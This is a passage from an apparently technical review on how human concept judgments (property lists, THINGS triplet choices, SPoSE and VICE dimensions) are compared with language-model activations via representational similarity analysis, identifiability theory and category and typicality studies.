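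When people list an object's properties, they leave many out. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022), in *VICE*, point out that someone may write that an animal "is found in Florida" and forget to write that it is an animal. If nobody lists "has lungs" for a robin, a researcher who treats the lists as complete will count a correct "has lungs" direction as wrong. Researchers can fix this with a second task in which people check every combination of object and property. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) quotes the instructions from one study that used both steps. Participants first wrote down about ten properties for each word, then entered a 1 or a 0 for every pair of object and property.

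Researchers can also choose the dimensions and ask people to rate things on them. Jeffrey Binder and colleagues used 65 dimensions, covering the senses, movement, space, time, emotion and social life, and asked how salient each was for a given concept. Affective ratings, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is, work the same way and make emotion a useful test case for concept directions. These ratings are the most direct data for the axis claim because they order things along a named dimension. But people can rate things on scales they would never otherwise use. For example, people could rank animals by how well each would fit in a suitcase, but that wouldn't make fitting in a suitcase part of their concept of an animal.

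### The triplet task and the THINGS data

In the triplet task, a person sees three items and picks the one least like the other two, which amounts to choosing the most similar pair. As Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) note in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, people don't have to give similarity a number or use a scale the same way as each other. The third item also provides context. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, people might pair a tomato with milk if the third item is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks.

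The largest set of triplet judgments uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 nameable kinds of object. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, report 4.70 million judgments from 12,340 online workers. In each trial, workers saw three photographs without names and chose the odd one out. The instructions told them to focus on the objects but didn't say how to choose, and the median answer took less than three seconds. The 4.70 million judgments exclude about 15 per cent of those collected, which came from workers who answered too fast or too repetitively, or who gave contradictory ages.

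Even this dataset covers less than half of one per cent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets. Each pair of objects appeared together about eight times on average, with randomly chosen third objects. Random sampling works well for learning how animals differ from tools, but poorly for learning how one animal differs from another. A category with 100 of the 1,854 objects would supply all three items in only about 700 of the 4.7 million trials.

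To judge a model's score on these choices, we need to know how predictable they are. Suppose 25 people see the same triplet, and 15 choose one item, 7 another and 3 the last. A model that gives a single answer can match at most 15 of the 25, or 60 per cent. The noise ceiling is the average of this best possible score over many triplets. Hebart and colleagues and their predecessors estimated it at between 67 and 69 per cent, using sets of 1,000 triplets shown to many people. Random guessing would score 33 per cent. The estimates are slightly too high, because they count whichever answer was most popular in the sample. Even if all 25 people guessed at random, the most popular answer would get about 43 per cent of the votes on average.

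The 67 per cent ceiling applies to a model that gives everyone the same answer. When people saw the same triplet again 16 to 20 trials later, they made the same choice about 86 per cent of the time. Hebart and colleagues treat this figure as an upper bound because some people may have remembered their first answer. Still, the gap between the two figures suggests that much of the unpredictability comes from stable differences between people rather than from careless clicking. A model fitted to one person might therefore exceed 67 per cent on that person's choices.

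### From choices to dimensions

Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding (SPoSE), a method developed by Zheng and colleagues, turns the choices into a short description of each object. It assumes that people compare objects on a limited number of dimensions and that each object has a value of zero or more on each one. The procedure has five steps.

1. Give each object *i* a list **x**ᵢ of 90 random numbers, one for each possible dimension.
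2. For each triplet, compute the similarity of every pair as a dot product, *S*ᵢⱼ = **x**ᵢ·**x**ⱼ.
3. Turn the three similarities into probabilities with the softmax function, *P*(*i*, *j*) = exp(*S*ᵢⱼ) / [exp(*S*ᵢⱼ) + exp(*S*ᵢₖ) + exp(*S*ⱼₖ)], where *P*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that a person picks *i* and *j* as the most similar pair.
4. Adjust all the numbers to minimise −Σ log *P*(chosen pair) + λ Σ|*x*|, without letting any of them fall below zero. The first term rewards good predictions, and the second penalises large numbers.
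5. Discard the dimensions on which almost every object is close to zero.

For example, suppose there are three dimensions, for animals, food and metal. A salmon has the values (1.5, 1, 0), a robin (1.8, 0, 0) and a fork (0, 0.6, 1.6). The similarities are 2.7 for salmon and robin, 0.6 for salmon and fork, and 0 for robin and fork. The softmax then gives an 84 per cent chance that a person pairs the salmon with the robin, 10 per cent that they pair the salmon with the fork, and 6 per cent that they pair the robin with the fork.

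As in a sparse autoencoder, the penalty leaves most entries near zero. It also merges duplicate dimensions. If an object has the value 1 on two identical dimensions, a single dimension with the value √2 would contribute the same amount to its similarities. Merging the two lowers their contribution to the sum in the penalty from 2 to about 1.41. A penalty on the squares of the numbers would be 2 either way, so it would not favor merging them. The penalty and the ban on negative numbers also help to fix the axes, since rotating the axes leaves the dot products unchanged.

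Zheng and colleagues chose λ by testing predictions on held-out choices. From the first 1.45 million judgments, they obtained 49 dimensions, which predicted 63.7 per cent of choices against a ceiling of 67.3 per cent. That is about nine-tenths of the way from guessing to the ceiling. With the full dataset, Hebart and colleagues obtained 66 dimensions and almost the same accuracy. Some of the new dimensions came from splitting old ones, such as one that had mixed "plant-related" with "green". The new dimensions also slightly improved predictions of similarity within categories, such as vehicles, in seven of eight comparisons with earlier ratings.

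Dimensions that fit triplet judgments well may not fit other judgments well. Zheng and colleagues scored each object's typicality by taking the dot product of its list of dimension values with the average list for its category. These scores correlated with human typicality ratings at 0.69 for weapons and 0.67 for vehicles, but only 0.34 for tools and −0.14 for animals. This may be partly because few triplets came from within a single category. A model that matched these dimensions perfectly could still get the typicality of animals wrong.

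VICE, a later method from Muttenthaler and colleagues, keeps the dot products and the softmax but replaces each number with a bell curve, whose width shows how uncertain the number is. It also replaces the penalty with a prior expectation that each number comes from one of two bell curves centred on zero, one narrow and one wide:

*p*(*x*) = π *N*(*x*; 0, σ²_narrow) + (1 − π) *N*(*x*; 0, σ²_wide)

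The narrow curve covers objects to which a dimension doesn't apply, and the wide one covers objects to which it does, letting their values vary freely. VICE then keeps a dimension only if more than five objects have a clearly positive value on it. Muttenthaler and colleagues ran both methods from 20 random starting points on three sets of triplets.

| Items in the triplets | Average dimensions, SPoSE | Average dimensions, VICE | Accuracy, SPoSE | Accuracy, VICE |
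|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,854 objects | 52 | 44 | 63.7% | 63.8% |
| 2,372 adjectives | 22 | 21 | 56.2% | 55.9% |
| 36 foods | 16 | 5 | 69.8% | 69.3% |

VICE found the same dimensions more reliably from run to run and needed less data. The table also shows that five dimensions explain the choices about food almost exactly as well as sixteen do, so we can't tell from the choices alone how many dimensions people use.

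### Who names the dimensions

The fitted dimensions come without names. To name one, a researcher sorts the objects by their values on it, looks at the photographs at the top and decides what they have in common. Martin Hebart, a co-author, named all 66 dimensions of the full dataset. He had also named the earlier 49, and those names mostly agreed with the ones participants gave.

Other researchers let participants name the dimensions. In *Neural and behavioral signatures of the multidimensionality of manipulable object processing*, people saw the ten objects from each end of a dimension, as pictures or as words, and suggested up to five labels for the difference. The researchers then looked for the labels that most people shared. This reduces the researchers' influence on the label, but the label still depends on the objects at the extremes and may describe those in between badly.

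Property lists offer a partial check. Zheng and colleagues predicted each of their 49 dimensions from the CSLB properties. One dimension depended mainly on properties of animals, another on "made of metal" and another on "is red". The median correlation between a dimension and its prediction was 0.58, so the properties accounted for about a third of the variation in a typical dimension. Gaps in the property lists could explain some of the remaining variation. Two dimensions can both be accurately named "animal" and still rank animals differently, so researchers comparing a model with people should compare the dimensions' values, not just their names.

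### How much people's concepts differ

Most of these datasets average over people, and the average may not describe any individual. Suppose half the population thinks of a penguin mainly as a bird and puts it close to the robin, while the other half thinks of it mainly as a swimmer and puts it close to the seal. The average places it midway between the two. A model that also placed it midway would match the averaged data perfectly, even though no person in the population places it there.

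Marti and colleagues tried to measure how common such differences are. They asked 1,799 people about either ten animals or ten American politicians. Each person got one target, such as a finch, and said which of two of the other nine was more similar to it. Each person judged all 36 possible pairs twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88 per cent of cases.

Marti and colleagues also report an average agreement between people of 50 per cent, and as little as 33 per cent for some concepts. These can't be simple rates of agreement, because two randomly chosen people will give the same answer to a question with two possible answers about half the time if the population is evenly split, and more often otherwise.

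Their statistical model gives better evidence. It groups people with similar answers, allows for individuals answering inconsistently, and uses few groups unless the data support more. It found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. The estimated chance that two people share the same version of an animal concept ranged from 14 to 70 per cent. A second experiment, which asked whether properties such as "smart" applied to each animal, found 6 to 11 versions. People agreed that seals are slippery but disagreed about whether they are graceful.

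The exact number of versions is uncertain because the model assumes that people fall into distinct groups, and it might divide a smooth range of opinion into several. Still, both experiments suggest that people differ from one another by more than their own inconsistency can explain. They also seem largely unaware of these differences. Participants typically guessed that about two-thirds of others would agree with them, even when hardly anyone did.

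Researchers who compare a model with people could therefore report how well it matches individuals or groups, as well as the average. They should also consider who made the judgments. The THINGS judgments come from online workers, and Muttenthaler and colleagues note that a chef might sort foods quite differently.

### Pictures, words and the choice of task

A language model reads the word "tomato", but participants in the THINGS study saw a photograph of a particular tomato. Zheng and colleagues note that people may group two objects just because both look very red in their pictures. They also found that their dimensions predicted properties such as "is pink" and "is flat" better than word vectors did, and suggest that these properties strongly affect people's choices but are less prominent in text. A language model may therefore disagree with the THINGS judgments because participants saw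 pictures, rather than because its concepts differ from theirs.

In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026) had 63 people judge 100 scenes and, separately, 100 captions of the same scenes. They concluded that the two sets of judgments share a common space. This may not hold for single nouns, because a caption describes much of what its picture shows, whereas a noun doesn't specify the colour or setting.

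Judgments also change with the question. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, separate groups judged triplets of the same 190 objects by how they look, what kind of thing they are or where they occur together. The THINGS instructions let each participant choose the basis for judging, so the resulting dimensions mix all three. The triplet task is also a poor way to detect the context effects Tversky found with Austria, Sweden and Hungary, because those three countries fill the triplet and researchers can't add Poland or Norway to see whether the judgment changes.

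Finally, THINGS covers only objects that can be photographed, and most words don't name such objects. By one set of ratings that Hill and colleagues cite, 72 per cent of the nouns and verbs in a large collection of British texts are more abstract than "war". Riesenhuber (2020), in *How the mind sees the world*, suggested presenting abstract concepts as words instead, and the adjective triplets in the table above partly do this. Their dimensions include size and negative feeling, and their noise ceiling is about 61 per cent, lower than for objects. None of these triplet datasets provides comparable human dimensions for concepts such as "truth" or "deception", which matter more to people monitoring AI models than most photographable objects do.

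## What representational similarity analysis can and cannot establish

Similarity ratings, drag-and-drop arrangements and triplet choices can all be converted into a table of how different each pair of items is. The same kind of table can be computed from a model's activations, and representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how well the two tables agree. Neuroscientists developed RSA to compare brain activity with computer models. It is the most direct test of the similarity claim, but even a perfect score does not settle the axis claim. An imperfect score can also be misleading about similarity.

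### The procedure

*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) sets out the method for brain data. A researcher comparing a language model with people would follow much the same steps.

1. Choose a set of items, such as 100 animals and tools.
2. Build a table of human judgments, with the dissimilarity of each pair of items in the cells. Build another from the model, using the distance between the two items' activations.
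3. Take the cells above the diagonal of each table, since those below it repeat the same numbers, and correlate the two lists.
4. Shuffle the items' names in one table and correlate again, thousands of times. If hardly any shuffle scores as high as the real pairing, the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance.
5. Compare the score with the noise ceiling.

Representational similarity analysis can compare two systems without working out which units in one correspond to which in the other. The 2013 review *Representational geometry* calls this the "representational dissimilarity trick". This matters even more when comparing a model with human judgments, which have no units to match.

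In step 3, Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlations, which use only the order of the dissimilarities, because human or brain measurements may not rise in proportion to distances in a model. The choice of rank correlation can still change which model scores highest. In a simulation where they knew the true table of dissimilarities, Spearman's rank correlation gave higher scores to two crude tables, which treated many pairs as equally dissimilar, than to the true one, while Kendall's τ_A gave the true table the highest score. Spearman's correlation could therefore favor a model that only separates animals from tools over one that also has the right structure among the animals.

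The shuffling test in step 4 is easy to pass because it only checks whether the tables are related at all. In the same simulation, all but one of the candidate tables were significantly related to the simulated brain data, including several with very small correlations. Nili and colleagues call this "a very low bar" and advise comparing many models with each other and with the noise ceiling.

Researchers estimate the noise ceiling by correlating each person's similarity table with the average table. Including that person in the average makes the estimate slightly too high, and leaving them out makes it slightly too low, so the ceiling lies between the two. A model that scores well below the ceiling is missing something that people share. If the ceiling is low and a model reaches it, researchers need better data before they look for a better model.

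### Why distances cannot single out axes

We can represent a rotation by a matrix *Q* with *Q*ᵀ*Q* = *I*. For any two activations *x* and *y*,

‖*Qx* − *Qy*‖² = (*x* − *y*)ᵀ*Q*ᵀ*Q*(*x* − *y*) = ‖*x* − *y*‖²

(*Qx*)·(*Qy*) = *x*ᵀ*Q*ᵀ*Qy* = *x*·*y*

The first line shows that straight-line distances stay the same. The second shows that dot products do too, and therefore so do lengths and cosines. Every cell of the table is unchanged, so any score computed from it is too. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) proves that this remains true after correcting for similarity between the inputs.

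Suppose people compare four animals by size and tameness, and a model's native axes are these axes rotated by 45 degrees. The model's first axis is then (size + tameness)/√2, and its second is (tameness − size)/√2.

| Animal | Size | Tameness | Model's first axis | Model's second axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrew | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wolf | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| Hamster | 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
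| Horse | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 0 |

The wolf is 2 units from the shrew and 2.83 from the hamster in both descriptions, and the other distances match too, so the model gets a perfect RSA score. But the wolf and the hamster have the same value on the model's first axis. If a researcher had labelled that axis "size" after seeing the horse at the top and the shrew at the bottom, RSA would not have revealed the mistake.

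If the distances match perfectly, the model must have some direction that orders these animals by size, because one set of points must be a rotated and perhaps shifted copy of the other. Here that direction runs from the shrew to the wolf. But the score doesn't show where this direction lies in the model's space or whether the model treats it differently from any other. If the score is imperfect, the model may have no direction at all for one of the human concepts. A model that ignored tameness, placing the shrew and the hamster at 0 and the wolf and the horse at 2, would still have a correlation of 0.5 with the human table.

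Four animals are also too few for the shuffling test. Of the 24 ways to assign their names, 8 leave this table unchanged, so even a perfect match would arise by chance a third of the time. Nili and colleagues' software requires at least 20 items.

City-block distance, which suits dimensions that people can attend to separately, would reveal the rotation. Pairs of the four animals are either 2 or 4 units apart on the axes of size and tameness, but all six pairs are 2.83 units apart on the model's axes.

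Correlation distance, a common choice in neuroscience, also depends on the axes, but only slightly. It is 1 minus the correlation between two activations across the model's units. According to *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024), this equals cosine distance after subtracting each activation's own mean. The activations (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a correlation of −0.5. A half-turn around the first axis changes the second activation to (0, −1, 0), and the correlation becomes +0.5. Only rotations that preserve the line on which all coordinates are equal are guaranteed to leave correlation distances unchanged. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists RSA in its usual form as sensitive to rotation but correlation itself as unaffected. The example shows that the second entry is wrong. Still, this dependence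 on the axes is of little help in finding concepts, because in a space of 3,072 dimensions it fixes one line and leaves the other 3,071 dimensions free to rotate.

Other similarity measures ignore different changes. The best known is centered kernel alignment (CKA). In its linear form, the researcher subtracts the average activation in each system and builds two tables of dot products, *G* and *H*. The score is

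CKA = Σ *G*ᵢⱼ*H*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *G*ᵢⱼ² · Σ *H*ᵢⱼ²)

This measure is the cosine between the two tables, and it is exactly 1 for the four animals and their rotated copy. The table below compares it with other measures from Klabunde and colleagues' survey.

| Measure | What it compares | Changes that leave the score the same |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with straight-line or cosine distances | Tables of dissimilarities | Rotations |
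| Linear CKA | Tables of dot products | Rotations, and rescaling everything equally |
| Procrustes distance | Activations, after the best rotation of one system | Rotations |
| Canonical correlation | The most strongly correlated weighted sums of units | Any invertible linear remix |
| Linear regression | How well one system predicts the other | Any invertible linear remix of the predicting system |
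| Soft matching | Single units, after the best pairing | Reordering units, and rescaling everything equally |

Of these methods, only soft matching compares native axes. Canonical correlation discards even the distances between items, and it can give any two systems a perfect score if a model has more units than there are items.

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that scores such as CKA measure how closely linear readouts from two systems agree on average. Even if the score is high, the systems may agree poorly on a particular concept, including the one a researcher has labelled.

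### What it would take to recover the axes

Additional assumptions can rule out rotations. Suppose that coordinates cannot be negative, as when each one measures how much of a property something has, and that the dot products must stay the same. The wolf (2, 0) and the hamster (0, 2) have a dot product of zero, so they cannot both have a positive coordinate on the same axis. In two dimensions, each animal must therefore lie on its own axis. This rules out the 45-degree rotation, which would give the wolf a coordinate of −1.41. The only change still allowed is swapping the two axes.

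This works because the wolf has no tameness and the hamster has no size. If they were at (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), we could rotate the axes by up to 14 degrees in either direction without making any coordinate negative. We can fix an axis exactly only if the data include items that have one property and lack the other.

Non-negativity also fails to settle how many axes there are. With a third dimension, "size" can split in two:

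- wolf (√2, √2, 0)
- hamster (0, 0, 2)
- horse (√2, √2, 2)

The shrew stays at zero, no coordinate is negative, and every dot product is unchanged. A preference for sparse descriptions rules this option out because the coordinates now add up to 9.66 instead of 8. SPoSE, the method that turns human triplet choices into dimensions, assumes both non-negativity and sparsity.

But a sparsity penalty leads to the right axes only if the coordinates on those axes are sparse. In the example, the absolute values of the rotated coordinates sum to 8.49, which is higher than the sum for size and tameness, so minimizing the penalty gives size and tameness. It would wrongly give those same axes even if people compared animals on the rotated ones.

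These assumptions are meant to ensure identifiability. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) defines a method as identifiable if, given enough data, it provably recovers the true underlying factors, up to harmless changes such as their order and scale. Distances alone don't make axes identifiable, but several theorems give conditions under which other information does.

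Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, study networks trained to classify inputs that depend on hidden variables. If the network has enough units, then in the best solution the part of the activations used for classification is a linear function of those variables, though each unit may mix many of them. If it has too few, the relationship is generally not linear and the activations distort the variables. They then prove that there are two ways to separate the mixtures into single variables.

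Each unit ends up encoding one variable if there are exactly as many units as variables, the variables are non-negative and usually small, activations can't be negative, and training favours low total activity. In simulations, all of Zhou and Klindt's networks recovered the variables up to a linear mixture, but only those with both sparse variables and non-negative activations recovered them individually.

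The other allows fewer units than variables. Suppose at most *k* variables are active at once, and any 2*k* of the variables' directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Two different sets of active variables then can't produce the same activation. Single units may still respond to mixtures, but a method that looks for the sparsest explanation can in principle recover each variable. This is the best theoretical argument for sparse autoencoders.

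Joshi and colleagues rely on variation between texts. Their example compares "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame", which differ in three concepts and share two. Their method learns from the differences between the activations of such pairs, without labels for which concepts changed. It recovers the concepts that vary if the activations encode them linearly and have at least as many dimensions as there are varying concepts, and if those concepts vary in enough different combinations. For every concept, each of the others must change in at least one pair where that concept stays fixed. The four animals meet this last condition, because the shrew and the wolf differ only in size and the shrew and the hamster differ only in tameness. With just the shrew and the horse, size and tameness would always change together and no method could separate them.

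These theorems assume that certain variables generated the data and show under what conditions a method will find them. They can't show that people's concepts are those variables. A method could perfectly recover how words occur in text and still fail to capture how people think about animals. The conditions are also hard to check in a real language model because nobody has a list of the true variables.

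### When the geometry itself misleads

Rotations don't affect the similarity claim, but systems that do the same thing can also differ in ways that change the distances. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four units that encode a position on a circle, such as a compass bearing. The units' preferred bearings are spaced 90 degrees apart, and each unit's activity is the cosine of the angle between its preferred bearing and the input, or zero if the cosine is negative.

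If the units' preferred bearings are north, east, south and west, each of those inputs activates one unit, and every pair of inputs has a cosine of 0. If we turn all the preferred bearings by 45 degrees, north and east share a unit and have a cosine of 0.5, while north and south still have a cosine of 0. A linear readout can recover the bearing exactly in both versions. But a table of human similarity judgments in which neighbouring bearings are more alike than opposite ones would match the second version perfectly. It could not be correlated with the first, because the cosines there are all equal.

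The two versions are equivalent only for tasks that treat all bearings alike. Everyday categories such as animals and tools rarely have such exact symmetries, so this problem probably matters most for properties like orientation.

Superposition, in which a model represents more properties than it has dimensions, may be widespread in language models. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, write an item's properties as a list *z* of *n* numbers and its activation as *Az*, a list of *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*. The dot product of two activations is *z*ᵀ*A*ᵀ*Az*′, so it depends on both the properties and how their directions overlap. If two models represent identical properties but give them unrelated random directions, their expected RSA score on tables of dot products is roughly *m*/(*m* + *n*), or about 0.09 with 1,000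 properties and 100 dimensions.

If one table were computed directly from the properties, as a human table might be, the same theory would give a score of about √(*m*/(*m* + *n*)), or 0.30. A model could therefore represent every property behind people's judgments and still score poorly. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, some pairs of systems that shared only part of their properties scored higher than heavily compressed pairs that shared all of them.

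These figures assume that properties are uncorrelated and that the arrangements have nothing in common. Real properties are correlated, as feathers, wings and beaks are, so large differences, such as those between birds and furniture, probably survive compression better. Liu and colleagues also found higher agreement between pretrained models when they compared sparse autoencoder latents instead of raw activations. They would expect this if superposition had hidden some of the agreement, although the autoencoder may also add structure.

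Measures that compare single units have the same problem. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, show that a unit that represents only one property has a correlation of 1/√3, or 0.58, with a unit that mixes that property equally with two others. They also trained small networks on the same 64 properties from different random starting points. The networks often distributed the properties they shared differently across their units, so low agreement between units doesn't show that two systems represent different things.

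Some properties also account for much more of the variance in a model's representations than others. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to report two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. The network learned both perfectly and used the same kind of readout for each. But in the layer just before the output, the easy property accounted for more than half of the variance and the hard one for only about 5 per cent. By RSA, the network looked very similar to one trained on the easy property alone and very different from one trained on the hard property alone. In a related experiment with several properties, networks trained only on hard ones looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy ones.

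Suppose a model represents both the size and tameness of the four animals, but the variance for size is ten times larger. Its correlation with the human table is 0.55, barely above the 0.50 of the model that doesn't represent tameness, and its correlation with that model is above 0.99. RSA would suggest that the model with both features hardly represents tameness, even if it can read off tameness exactly and use it whenever needed.

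Lampinen and colleagues traced the bias partly to learning order, since training on the hard property first narrowed the gap. Hard properties can also be computed in several ways that produce different distances. Similarly, if two people reach the same judgments through different internal structures, the difference counts as noise when their brain activity is compared, so a model can reach the noise ceiling without capturing what either person computes.

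The choice of items can also make agreement look too high. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of hair and eyes, which occur together in images of faces. A model that relies on hair and one that relies on eyes could therefore have a high CKA score. In an experiment they describe, similarity between models dropped sharply when researchers generated images in which such properties no longer occurred together. Similarly, if every item is a bird that has feathers and flies, the comparison can't show whether people and a model rely on the same property. A better test would include penguins, which have feathers but don't fly, and bats, which fly but have no feathers.

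### Whether hard tasks force the axes to match

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that when a task is hard enough, networks with matching geometry also have matching axes. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant turns one network's activations into the other's, and strongly aligned if single units match, apart from their order and scale. They prove that if two networks are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers, every unit the task uses must match.

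The proof depends on the non-linear function between the layers. A common one is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose one network represents the four animals by their size and tameness relative to the average animal, and another uses the same axes rotated by 45 degrees. Before the ReLU, a rotation turns one network's activations into the other's.

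| Animal | Size and tameness | After the ReLU | Rotated axes | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrew | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−1.41, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Wolf | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, −1.41) | (0, 0) |
| Hamster | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) |
| Horse | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) |

After the ReLU, the second network represents the shrew and the wolf identically, while the first still represents them differently. No linear map can restore the lost difference, so if the next layer of the first network uses size, the two networks can't be weakly aligned at that layer. If they are aligned at both layers, they must have been using the same axes.

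At least a fraction *m*/*d* of the units must match, where *d* is the number of units in the layer and *m* is the fewest that any solution to the task can use. If a layer has 1,000 units and every solution needs at least 600, at least 60 per cent must match. For easy tasks *m* may be small, so the theorem may guarantee little.

A further theorem assumes alignment only at the final layer. If the networks have no redundant units, alignment there implies alignment at every earlier layer, except in cases that have probability zero when weights are chosen at random. Yamins and Nayebi also prove approximate versions of both theorems. If they are right about real networks, sufficiently hard tasks largely determine which axes a network uses, so the axes are more than a convenient way to describe activations.

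It is uncertain whether real networks meet the conditions. Yamins and Nayebi expect *m*/*d* to be moderate or high in many trained networks, partly because larger models keep improving, but they haven't measured it. They also see no reason to expect training to steer networks towards the exceptional cases, though it might. When the conditions fail, networks with the same design and task can arrange shared properties differently. This happened in Longon and colleagues' small networks, probably because they had too few units to solve the task fully and each learned a different partial solution.

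RSA also has a limited role in the theory. Near-perfect CKA implies good weak alignment, so high scores at neighbouring layers could support a claim that two networks share axes, if the other conditions hold. But low scores prove little, because redundant units can reduce them. If a model had a second copy of its size unit, its RSA score with the human table of four animals would fall from 1 to 0.83, even though the model couldn't compute anything new. Yamins and Nayebi show how to remove such redundancy before comparing systems.

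In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. Researchers look for many concept directions in this stream. The theory applies to the attention heads and hidden units inside each layer but gives no special status to the stream's native axes, so it can't be used to validate a concept direction there.

Applying the theory to human concepts is harder still. The theory compares solutions to the same task at two neighbouring layers. People don't learn by predicting the next token, and their similarity judgments provide only one table. Even if a brain and a language model shared axes, people might not have words for them.

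## Studies comparing categories, similarity and typicality in language models

Studies tend to find fairly good agreement between language models and people on which things belong to the same category and which are similar, but have found almost none on typicality, such as whether a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Part of this difference probably reflects what the models have learned, but much of it comes from how researchers read the activations and which human judgments they compare them with.

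### Sorting items into categories

*From Tokens to Thoughts* is the largest comparison, covering more than 40 models. The researchers combined three classic typicality datasets, two by Rosch and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg, into 1,049 items in 34 categories such as furniture, fruit and birds. For each item, they took the input embedding, the list of numbers a model looks up for a word before any processing. They also took the item's activation at each layer as the model processed a short sentence such as "This is a robin." They then grouped the items using k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters, with each point close to the centre of its cluster. They set the number of clusters to match the number of human categories, but didn't give the algorithm the human labels.

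Adjusted mutual information (AMI) measures how well such clusters match the categories. If *U* is the human division of the items and *V* is the model's, then

AMI = (*I*(*U*; *V*) − E[*I*]) / (max(*H*(*U*), *H*(*V*)) − E[*I*])

*I*(*U*; *V*) is how much information an item's cluster gives about its category. *H* is the information needed to specify which group an item belongs to in one of the divisions, and E[*I*] is the average value of *I* for random clusters of the same sizes. AMI is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a chance match. It can be much lower than the share of items sorted correctly. If 100 birds and 100 tools fall into two clusters, each with 90 items of one kind and 10 of the other, 90% of the items are sorted correctly but AMI is about 0.53.

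*From Tokens to Thoughts* reports an AMI of about 0.45 for input embeddings, rising to about 0.55 at the best layer. The figure for input embeddings is doubtful, because none of the individual model scores listed in an appendix reaches 0.3. Bolik and colleagues repeated the test with eight models and a similar clustering method, and got 0.06 to 0.12 for input embeddings and 0.30 to 0.49 at the best layer. Most of the agreement therefore seems to appear only after a model has processed the word in a sentence. Both groups chose the best layer using the human categories, which makes the best-layer figures slightly too high.

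Model size made no consistent difference in English, though larger models did better when the researchers translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. Encoders such as BERT, which are trained to represent a passage rather than to continue it, matched or beat text generators many times their size. In OLMo-7B, whose training snapshots are public, AMI rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps and improved slowly after that.

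Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might do better, since researchers train them to break activations into parts that people can interpret. Bolik and colleagues tested this by describing each word as the set of latents active on it. They measured the similarity of two words as the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If "robin" and "crow" each activate 60 latents and share 40, their similarity is 40/80, or 0.5. For each model, the table gives the AMI for ordinary activations at the best layer and for the best available SAE.

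| Model | Activations | Best SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 |

The three largest Gemma models appear to be exceptions only because the table shows the best of each Gemma model's six SAEs. The average over the six was lower than the score for ordinary activations in every case. Latents therefore give some support to the category claim, but no more than the activations they come from.

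### Ranking items by typicality

*From Tokens to Thoughts* tests typicality by taking the cosine between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlating these cosines with human ratings. This amounts to testing one concept direction, the line from the origin through the model's point for "bird", after correcting for the lengths of the activations. If the axis claim holds for that direction, "robin" should score higher than "penguin".

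The rank correlation was below 0.2 for most models. With input embeddings, Llama 3.1 70B scored between 0.12 and 0.16 on the three datasets, and BERT scored between 0.25 and 0.38. On the largest dataset, with 552 items, a correlation of 0.1 is statistically significant but accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in the ranks.

The layers that were best for categories were generally worse for typicality. On those 552 items, Llama 3 70B's typicality score fell from 0.16 with input embeddings to 0.02 at the layer with the best clusters, and BERT's fell from 0.28 to 0.15. This may be because a layer that places all the birds close together and away from the tools also shrinks the differences between birds.

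The low scores can't be entirely due to the human ratings, which are half a century old and which people disagree about. Word2Vec, a 2013 method for learning word embeddings from text, scored between 0.35 and 0.44 on the same ratings, so text contains more information about typicality than this test recovers from much larger models.

Overlap between sets of latents did no better. Bolik and colleagues computed its correlation with typicality separately for each category, and it was close to zero for most categories, models, layers and types of SAE. The overlaps did track the cosines between the same model's activations. By this measure, the SAEs mostly preserved the model's own similarity structure instead of revealing a more human one.

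However, the overlap measure counts a latent only as on or off, and ignores how strongly it activates. Suppose a latent has an activation of 5 for "robin" and 1 for "penguin". These activations rank the two birds by typicality as people do, but the measure counts the latent as on for both. The result is therefore evidence that sets of active latents don't follow typicality, but it doesn't show whether the strength of a single "bird" latent does.

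### Whether models compress more than people do

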